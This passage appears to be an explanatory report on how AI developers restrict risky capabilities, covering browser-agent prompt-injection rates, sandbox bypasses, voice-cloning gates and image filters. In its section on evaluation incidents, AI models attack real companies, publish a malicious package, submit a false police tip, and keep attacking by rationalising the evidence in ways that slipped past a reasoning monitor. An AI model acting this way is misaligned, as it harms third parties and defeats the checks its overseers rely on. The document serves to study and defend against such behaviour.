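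Willison (2026) inferred from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI has said that safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features, which largely supports his inference. It has labelled those features "Elevated Risk" but lets users decide whether to use them. Personal users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

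OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode will stop every theft, and researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported on 6 November 2026 that the weakness was in a feature that previews web pages inside ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can reach, and asked for the user's approval before a preview contacted an outside site. But pop-up windows could open outside the sandbox, where the limits did not apply. The bypass used a channel the designers had left open, so the model did not need to regain a forbidden tool. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

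### Claude's browser agent

Anthropic's browser agent, now called Claude in Chrome, is harder to restrict in this way. It uses websites that a person has already logged into, so it can easily have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, all at the same time. Anthropic began with a pilot for 1,000 users in August 2025. The company blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, let users choose which other sites Claude could visit, and had Claude ask before high-risk actions such as purchases.

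Blocking a site prevents the agent from reading planted instructions there and from acting on the user's account there. But attackers can plant instructions on many other sites, including in ordinary email, so Anthropic also relied on training and classifiers. It has published how often attacks succeed with and without these added safeguards:

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
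|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (2025 safeguards) |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The pilot figures come from 123 test cases in which Claude acted without asking for approval. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. When Anthropic reported the 1.4% figure in November, it acknowledged that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk, but it still opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers.

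Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the 2026 results. These rates depend heavily on the test. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in the older test but 16.7% succeeded in the newer one, for which professional attackers had supplied stronger attacks. The 0% for Opus 5 is a real improvement because it comes from the harder test, but a still harder test might produce a different figure. With the same safeguards, 0.3% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic considered low-severity.

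As the results improved, Anthropic loosened the restrictions. It released the extension to all paying users in 2026 and let Claude act without approval for each step. A classifier now compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still listed adult and piracy sites as blocked, but Claude could open financial sites with the user's permission. Anthropic still advises against using the extension to manage money or handle medical information. Companies can further limit Claude to a list of approved sites.

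### Tests with unintended internet access

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had reached the internet during tests it believed were offline. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open.

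Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and reported one more such case, in which the model was an early Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January 2026.

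Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block its access. In these tests it may also have made matters worse, because the models could mistake real systems for part of the simulation. At first Anthropic gave this confusion as the main explanation for the incidents and described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. According to Anthropic, the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it was willing to cause harm to finish its task. More accurate instructions alone would therefore probably not have been a reliable safeguard for this model.

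Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now requires testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than factual claims. It also added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape, blocks them before the software carries them out, and alerts a person.

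Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which were not running during the tests, would have blocked all three. But another monitor, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

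Further problems became public in October, this time on websites that models had been free to visit. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes one from July. Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about a murder to a police website. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police. In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic said most of the behaviour it reported involved Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't otherwise finish a task.

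The false tip also shows a gap in the Rule of Two. The rule reduces the damage an attacker can do through an agent, but the Philadelphia case involved no attacker. An agent that reads public pages and fills in forms, but has no access to private data, meets Meta's rule without human approval. Meta gives a research assistant of this kind as an example of a compliant design.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The block, if it works, prevents similar accidents, but it makes tests of web agents less realistic. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that some evaluations might need internet access, and that testers would have to weigh realism against risk.

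### Ways around a missing tool

An agent that can run code may be able to rebuild a tool that its developer left out. If it has a network connection, it can fetch a web page with a few lines of code, so removing its browser achieves little by itself. The developer also has to restrict network access, as OpenAI did for code that ChatGPT agent ran. Agents may also find missing resources online. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and nobody had given it one. Most email providers required a phone number, so it tried to get money to buy one, then found a free provider that didn't require one.

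A sealed network is much harder to get around, but it is sealed by software, which can have flaws. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and uses its own models to look for ways out. As models get better at finding flaws, developers will have to keep strengthening these barriers.

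When a person must approve each action, Meta warns that they may confirm a warning without reading it. Someone who sees dozens of harmless requests a day has little reason to study the next one. ChatGPT's Watch Mode can detect whether a user is present but not whether they are paying attention. Automatic approval avoids this problem but brings back the risk of a classifier's mistakes. When Anthropic tested the classifiers behind its automatic approval feature on its three main incidents, they would have blocked two.

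The developer may also not control which tools a model gets. Many companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answers. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the customer's software carries it out. Leaving a browser out of a chatbot therefore does not stop an API customer from connecting one to the same model. The developer can still monitor the text that passes through its servers and close accounts that break its rules.

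The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, has made such combinations easier. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, business customers can use MCP to add their own connections to ChatGPT. Willison warns that users who mix tools from different sources can create all three conditions for data theft without noticing. One MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, created all three by itself because it could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code, and publish changes.

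The services that an agent connects to can also limit what it does. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there. A company can give the agent a login that lets it read email but not send or delete it. The email service will then refuse those actions whichever model or tools the company uses.

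## Limiting a voice model to approved voices

OpenAI could not restrict GPT-4o's voices by leaving out a tool, because the network that understands speech also produces it. Older systems used separate models for these jobs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Only text passed between them, so the model that spoke never received the user's voice and could not copy it. But the chain was slow and lost information.

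GPT-4o takes in audio directly. It builds its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the whole conversation so far, including the user's speech. People usually keep the same voice from one sentence to the next, so a model that learns to predict recorded speech also learns to continue a voice it has just heard, without separate training in imitation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a similar ability in Voice Engine, an earlier model that reads text aloud. Voice Engine learned from recordings and their transcripts to predict the sounds that different speakers would make. It could then read any text in a new person's voice from a 15-second sample, without further training.

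In rare cases during OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o imitated a user's voice without being asked. In a clip described by Futurism, the model shouts "No!" for no apparent reason and then continues in a voice very close to the user's. One plausible explanation is that the model lost track of whose turn it was and began predicting what the user would say next. OpenAI was more worried that someone would upload a recording of another person and ask for a speech in that person's voice to commit fraud or spread false information.

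### How the GPT-4o gate worked

The gate that OpenAI described in August 2024 worked in four steps:

1. OpenAI put a sample of the chosen preset voice in the system message, the material that a developer places at the start of a conversation before the user says anything.
2. In the later stages of training, all the spoken answers that OpenAI gave the model as ideal examples used the voice in the system message. This taught the model to take its voice from the developer's sample and not from the user.
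3. While the model spoke, a separate classifier compared the sound with the chosen preset.
4. If the speaker did not match, the system blocked the speech and ended the conversation.

The first two steps use the model's ability to imitate. OpenAI says it used this ability to generate the voices in ChatGPT, so removing it from the weights would have damaged the product. The company instead tried to control which voice the model imitated.

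The classifier checks the sound of the voice, so a user can't get past it with a clever argument. A jailbreak might get the model to change its voice, but the new voice would still have to sound enough like the preset to pass. Such a voice would be little use for impersonating anyone else, unless that person sounded like the voice actor. However, the classifier needs some audio before it can detect a wrong voice, so the user may hear a moment of it.

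OpenAI published these results for the classifier:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 100% |
| Other languages | 95% | 100% |

OpenAI warned that the system might end more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. The precision figures don't measure how often this happened to ordinary users, since real deviations are probably much rarer in everyday use than in OpenAI's test.

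Poor sound quality could also make it harder to keep a model to its approved voices. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* notes that background noise, echoes and poor recordings made GPT-4o's safety measures less robust in general, and that OpenAI was still working on a fix.

### What 100% recall proves

A classifier that catches every deviation in a test may still miss some in real use. How many it could miss depends on the size of the test. OpenAI did not give that size with its result, so the numbers below are illustrative.

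If the classifier misses 1% of deviations, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching every deviation in a test of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%).

More generally, if the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often use a 95% confidence limit, which is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n:

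| Deviations tested, with none missed | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Here n counts only the deviations. Clips in which the model used the right voice matter for precision but provide no evidence about misses.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. OpenAI's deviations included samples of its other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and various recordings of people. The clips with picked-up voices are closest to the failure that OpenAI wanted to prevent. If a test of 300 contained only 30 of them, the true miss rate for those clips could still be about 10%, even though the limit for the whole test was 1%. OpenAI also limited its claim to "meaningful" deviations, so the result depends partly on which differences it considered meaningful.

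A 1% miss rate would matter little for accidental voice changes. If the model drifted into another voice in one conversation out of 10,000 (an invented figure), the classifier would miss a drift in about one conversation out of a million. But if someone found a way to make the model change its voice on demand, the classifier would be the main obstacle, and that person could keep trying until OpenAI closed the account.

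### Why a short list is easier to enforce than a ban

OpenAI could instead have let GPT-4o use any voice except those of real people. A classifier enforcing that rule might recognise celebrities, but it could not recognise a private person without a sample of their voice. Fraudsters do imitate private people. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* mentions scammers who used AI voices to pose as family members in distress. The classifier would also need to determine whether the person had consented, which it could not do from a recording of their ordinary speech.

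With a list of permitted voices, the classifier only has to decide whether the speech matches the voice chosen for the conversation. The developer has recordings of that voice and can make as many more as it needs for training and testing. If the model produces an unexpected voice, the classifier should find that it doesn't match, and the system will block it. Under a ban on certain voices, an unexpected voice would get through unless the classifier recognised it as forbidden.

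A developer has no such list for copyrighted music, and there are far too many songs to compare each output with all of them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material and built filters to block music. In a limited early release of the voice feature, it also told the model not to sing at all. It is easier to check whether the model is singing than whether a tune is copyrighted, but this rule also blocks a lot of harmless singing.

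OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess how intelligent a speaker was but to answer cautiously about their accent. It responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60% in an early version. This score isn't directly comparable with the voice classifier's because the tests differ, but deciding which questions to answer requires more judgement than matching a known voice.

The main drawback of a short list is that it excludes legitimate voices along with harmful ones. A user who has lost the ability to speak can't have the model speak in their own voice, and an author can't create a different voice for each character. The list also doesn't restrict what the voices say, so an approved voice can read out a fraudulent script. OpenAI therefore checked transcripts of GPT-4o's speech with a separate classifier.

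### OpenAI's current voice models

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Live replaced GPT-4o's voice feature as the default in ChatGPT. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time. It has nine preset voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says safeguards prevent it from imitating real people. A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and outside developers on 19 November. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that this version keeps its voice and accent more consistent when a conversation changes language.

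For the first version, OpenAI had staff and outside testers try impersonation and other misuse without the finished product's filters. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default". The company therefore concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and users' emotional reliance on the model.

This suggests that GPT-Live keeps to its assigned voice fairly well even without a classifier. But the card does not report how many times the testers tried to make it imitate someone, or the precision or recall of a voice check. The system can still copy voices, since OpenAI lets approved customers use GPT-Live with a voice copied from a recording.

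Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also added SynthID, a hidden watermark that software can detect, to supported audio from GPT-Live. OpenAI offers a public tool for checking files. The watermark can help someone trace a fake recording, but it does not stop anyone from making one.

Developers have more choice of voices than ChatGPT users. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a wider range of preset voices, with more accents, dialects and languages. From 16 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, all API customers could also create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a medium pitch and a Scottish accent. Each organisation can save up to 100 of these custom voices.

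This replaces a short list with a very large range of possible voices, so OpenAI has added bans on requesting a child's voice or an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. A classifier could still check that GPT-Live keeps to the saved voice, but not whether that voice resembles a real person's. The risk of such a resemblance is probably much smaller than when a voice is copied from a recording, because a few sentences of description capture far less of what makes a voice recognisable. That may be why OpenAI opened this feature to every API customer but kept copying from recordings restricted.

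### Voice Engine, from preview to restricted sale

OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from a recorded sample, in late 2022. It used the model in public products long before it let anyone else choose a voice to copy. Voice Engine began to power ChatGPT's voice feature in September 2023. Two months later, OpenAI released a service that read developers' text aloud in six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording of a voice actor.

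BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI intended to launch the model for developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100 developers but scaled this back after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists. By late March it had shared the model with about 10 developers.

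OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explained that the company would preview its voice model but not release it widely, and noted that the risks were especially prominent in an election year. OpenAI's partners had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

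The preview also included a use that the restriction would prevent. Doctors at Lifespan, a US health system, used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. A preset voice could have read her words aloud, but it would not have sounded like her.

OpenAI urged banks to stop using customers' voices as proof of identity, whether or not it released Voice Engine, because it did not assume that withholding its own model would stop voice copying from spreading.

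In May 2025, more than a year after the preview, only a small group of partners had access. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a service called Custom Voices, though OpenAI still limited it to eligible customers for safety reasons. In autumn 2026, customers who wanted to copy a voice from a recording still had to apply through OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI's current guide does not mention Voice Engine, so the service may run on newer models, but it offers much the same capability, now as a commercial product for approved organisations.

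### Consent checks

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, it argued that any broad release of the technology should include a way to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block copies that sounded too much like prominent people.

The current service has a form of the first protection. OpenAI requires two recordings from each speaker. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic version. The second is the sample to copy, which can last up to 60 seconds. The system rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or if the recordings come from different people. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. The guide does not describe a no-go list.

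The fixed sentence is useful because an ordinary recording of someone, such as an interview or a voicemail greeting, won't contain it. Matching the speakers then links the consent to the voice the customer wants to copy. This is a much stronger check than asking customers to promise they have permission, because someone planning fraud will readily promise that.

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, examined voice-copying services from six companies and found that four had failed to take basic steps to prevent unauthorised copying. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Their users only had to tick a box, or make a similar statement, to confirm that they had the right to copy the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) adds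 that the researchers easily made copies from publicly available audio, and that no technical measure checked for the speaker's consent.

The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, had somewhat better protections. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports concluded that users could easily get around it.

Consumer Reports did not test OpenAI, and the companies it did test may have changed their checks since. The Descript result is still a reason for caution about OpenAI's system, which also relies on a recorded statement. However, an impostor must first gain access to OpenAI's system as an approved customer, and OpenAI can withdraw that access later. Neither protection applies when someone copies a voice on their own computer with a model whose weights are free to download.

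## Restricting pictures of people

A voice assistant is still useful if it has only nine approved voices, but an image generator with nine approved faces would be nearly useless. Developers of image generators therefore have to ban certain pictures of people and allow the rest. They worry most about sexual pictures of children and about deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people.

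### The available controls

When an image generator runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can:

- switch off all pictures of people;
- refuse to edit uploaded photographs of real people, or of some of them;
- bar certain groups, such as children or public figures;
- limit the feature by country, by the user's age, or to paying accounts;
- check each request before making the picture, and each picture before showing it.

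A developer can also leave image generation out of a model altogether, as Meta did with the public version of Chameleon.

OpenAI once tried to stop its DALL·E models from making any picture of a public figure. It relaxed this rule for adult public figures when it gave GPT-4o an image generator in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists satire, history and education among the reasons, and describes an opt-out for public figures. OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of famous children, and at launch it did not let users edit realistic photographs of any child. It also compared every upload with known images of child sexual abuse, and banned users who uploaded a match.

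To enforce the rule on editing, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploaded pictures into realistic adults, realistic children and neither. Its test included 1,113 realistic pictures of children. The classifier identified 97% of them, but only 80% of the pictures it labelled as children were labelled correctly. OpenAI set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so the rule will sometimes stop young-looking adults from editing their own photographs.

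Google lets businesses that build on its models choose a rule for themselves. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference page that Google updated in April 2026, lists four values for a setting named PersonGeneration:

| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| ALLOW_ALL | The model can make pictures of adults and children |
| ALLOW_ADULT | The model can make pictures of adults but not children |
| ALLOW_NONE | The model cannot make pictures of people |
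| PERSON_GENERATION_UNSPECIFIED | The model decides whether to include people |

A furniture shop could choose ALLOW_NONE and lose very little. But none of the four options distinguishes real people from invented ones. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* explains that "adults only" includes celebrities in the version of the setting for Google's older Imagen models. A business that wants to prevent deepfakes therefore needs other safeguards.

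According to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, the video model Veo 3.1 can show people of all ages in a video made from a written description, but only adults in one made from an uploaded picture. The rule for pictures is probably stricter because an uploaded picture might show a real child. In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, Veo 3.1 can show only adults in either case. The older Veo 2 shows no people in those places unless the developer changes the setting.

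Broad rules like these inconvenience honest users. In a forum post, *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, an advertiser complained that Veo would not animate family scenes generated by Google's image model. The advertiser called this a false positive, but Veo may have been correctly applying Google's adults-only rule. In another, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a user reported that Imagen would draw a dog walking in a sunny park but not a man walking the dog. According to the error message, only approved accounts could make pictures containing people.

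### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI released the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), each request passes through three checks:

1. Classifiers read the request before it reaches the image model and refuse it if it breaks OpenAI's rules. In the 2025 version, the chat model did this job by declining to start the image tool.
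2. A monitor examines the text and any pictures that go into the image tool. The monitor is a separate model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules.
3. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested the system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then measured how many of the forbidden pictures its safeguards would have caught in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before it draws.

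| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Using two kinds of check helped. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of those.

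Together, the checks caught a smaller share of forbidden pictures in thinking mode, but users would have seen one about equally often, in 0.8% of attempts compared with 0.9% in standard mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, so the checks had fewer forbidden pictures to catch. Those that remained may have been harder to recognise. The figures also depend on the grader's accuracy, because any violation it missed was counted as a safe picture.

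OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, gives results for a new set of hostile prompts. Images 2.0 showed a forbidden picture for 1.64% of them, and the main 2.5 model for 1.09%. For sexual content, the rates were 2.07% and 0.52%. That drop may amount to only three pictures, since the percentages fit a test of 193 sexual prompts in which the old model showed four forbidden pictures and the new one showed one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in how often they showed forbidden pictures.

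Neither card gives a rate of false positives. OpenAI did publish one for the March 2025 generator, which it tested with and without refusals by the chat model:

| Prompts | Refusals by the chat model | Forbidden output | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers attacking the system | Off | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| From human testers attacking the system | On | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Based on realistic use | Off | 7.1% | 0.4% |
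| Based on realistic use | On | 6.8% | 0.7% |

With the testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining forbidden output but more than doubled the wrong refusals. With the realistic prompts, they made little difference to either. The testers' prompts often came close to the limits of what OpenAI allows, where mistakes are most likely, so the 0.7% better reflects what ordinary users experienced. Someone who regularly works near those limits, such as a medical illustrator, probably saw more refusals.

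People outside OpenAI have also found gaps. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported that a researcher at the security company Mindgard had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent pictures of women. The women were not real people, but Mindgard pointed to earlier research suggesting that ChatGPT could also produce nude deepfakes of real people.

### Google's pause of pictures of people in Gemini

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024 and switched off pictures of people about three weeks later. The feature had shown historical figures as the wrong race. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

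Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). First, because Google's users live all over the world, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people for prompts such as football players, but it had not accounted for prompts where a range makes no sense, such as a particular historical scene. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

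Google therefore imposed this restriction mainly because the feature worked badly, rather than because people were misusing it. Some of the original tuning, though, had been meant to prevent misuse, including violent pictures and pictures of real people. The pause was also much broader than the faults required, since Gemini users could not make even an ordinary picture of a person while it lasted.

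The total ban lasted just over six months. On 28 August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), Google announced that pictures of people would return over the following days with a newer model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, only paying subscribers would get them at first, and only in English. Google also replaced the total ban with narrower bans on realistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

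### Grok's sexualised edits of real people

Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok. Users can ask Grok's account on X to make or alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In summer 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Euronews (2026).

On 29 December 2025, X offered users a new feature for altering real photographs, according to an article on Newswav. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

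Two groups independently estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% were sexualised, or about three million over 11 days. Its figure is higher partly because it included images of men and children.

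The Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Because the count is so small, sampling error means the true number could be from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some of the adult images may therefore have been harmless. Even so, the scale was new. For comparison, Conger and colleagues mention that one of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023.

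X restricted the feature in two main steps:

1. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers.
2. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that this applied to subscribers too.

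The share of revealing pictures on X fell sharply. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics reports that 53% of about 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced the ban around the time of that second measurement, so the ban can't explain most of the fall. X may have added other safeguards before announcing them.

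After the ban, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics found that the pictures there could be far more explicit than those on X.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a June 2026 WIRED investigation. Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. But Grok's service was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women.

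Other companies' products had much less visible abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* gives ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image model as examples, and takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards can limit abuse. The comparison is some evidence for that, but Grok posted its pictures publicly, where researchers could count them, and abuse in a private chat is much harder to see.

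### What the paywall achieved

Limiting the feature to subscribers significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted, according to Conger and colleagues, as expected given that most X users don't pay. TechSpot suggests the limit may also deter subscribers from making something illegal, because X has their details and card numbers.

The paywall still left some free ways to use the feature. Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* cites The Verge's finding that any X user could still use Grok's editing tools without paying. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) adds that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for free. Belanger's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* (2026) points out that many news outlets had reported that X had closed the feature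 to non-paying users based on Grok's replies to users.

A subscriber who paid $8 could also still request the same picture without the consent of the person in the photograph. A fee mostly deters casual users, but the Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific accounts had posted a substantial share of the abuse it studied. Suspending those accounts would have been a more direct response. X extended its restrictions to subscribers less than a week later, which suggests that the paywall had not been enough.

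Google also started with paying users when it brought back pictures of people in Gemini. But it used payment to limit an early release and kept separate bans on pictures of minors and identifiable people, while X at first announced only the paywall.

### Regulators and the law

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether Grok's images broke their laws. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reports that British ministers warned X it could face heavy fines or be blocked. The European Commission said it would assess whether X's changes protected people in the EU, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

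Particle.news reports that X and xAI blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. Elsewhere they had more choice about what to remove, though the threat of fines probably still influenced them.

A company can comply with some laws on sexual deepfakes without disabling a feature. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including those made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. A company can meet that requirement without changing its image generator, because the duty begins only after someone has published the picture. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies before publication, making it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. This covers the use of an image generator, but liability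 falls first on the user.

### Why bans on pictures leak more than a list of voices

X had no approved pictures to compare new ones with, as OpenAI had with voice recordings, so when it banned "revealing clothing" it had to decide which clothes counted. Any definition would still allow some abusive pictures of people in slightly less revealing clothes, such as the leotards and one-piece swimsuits that X's ban missed. Banning those clothes too would stop more abuse, but it would also block harmless pictures of gymnasts and swimmers.

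Whether a picture is harmless or abusive can also depend on facts it does not show. A woman may edit a beach photograph of herself for fun, and a stranger may make the same edit to humiliate her. As with voices, a classifier can't check for consent, and it usually can't tell whether a realistic face belongs to a real person. The developer could try to look faces up, but naming people in photographs is another capability that developers withhold.

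Harmless parts can also combine into a banned picture. A portrait of a politician and a picture of a hospital bed are each harmless, but a realistic picture of that politician in the bed could mislead voters the day before an election. A system that checks each part separately may approve both. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that considers the uploaded pictures and the written request together. Checking the finished picture also helps, because the parts have been combined by then. That may be one reason the image check on Images 2.0 caught more than the prompt check did.

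Banning all pictures of people comes closest to the precision of an approved list, because detecting a person is much easier than judging how a picture affects them. OpenAI's 2025 classifier recognised 99% of the realistic people in its test, but labelled only 78% of the adults as adults.

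## Sending risky requests to a weaker model

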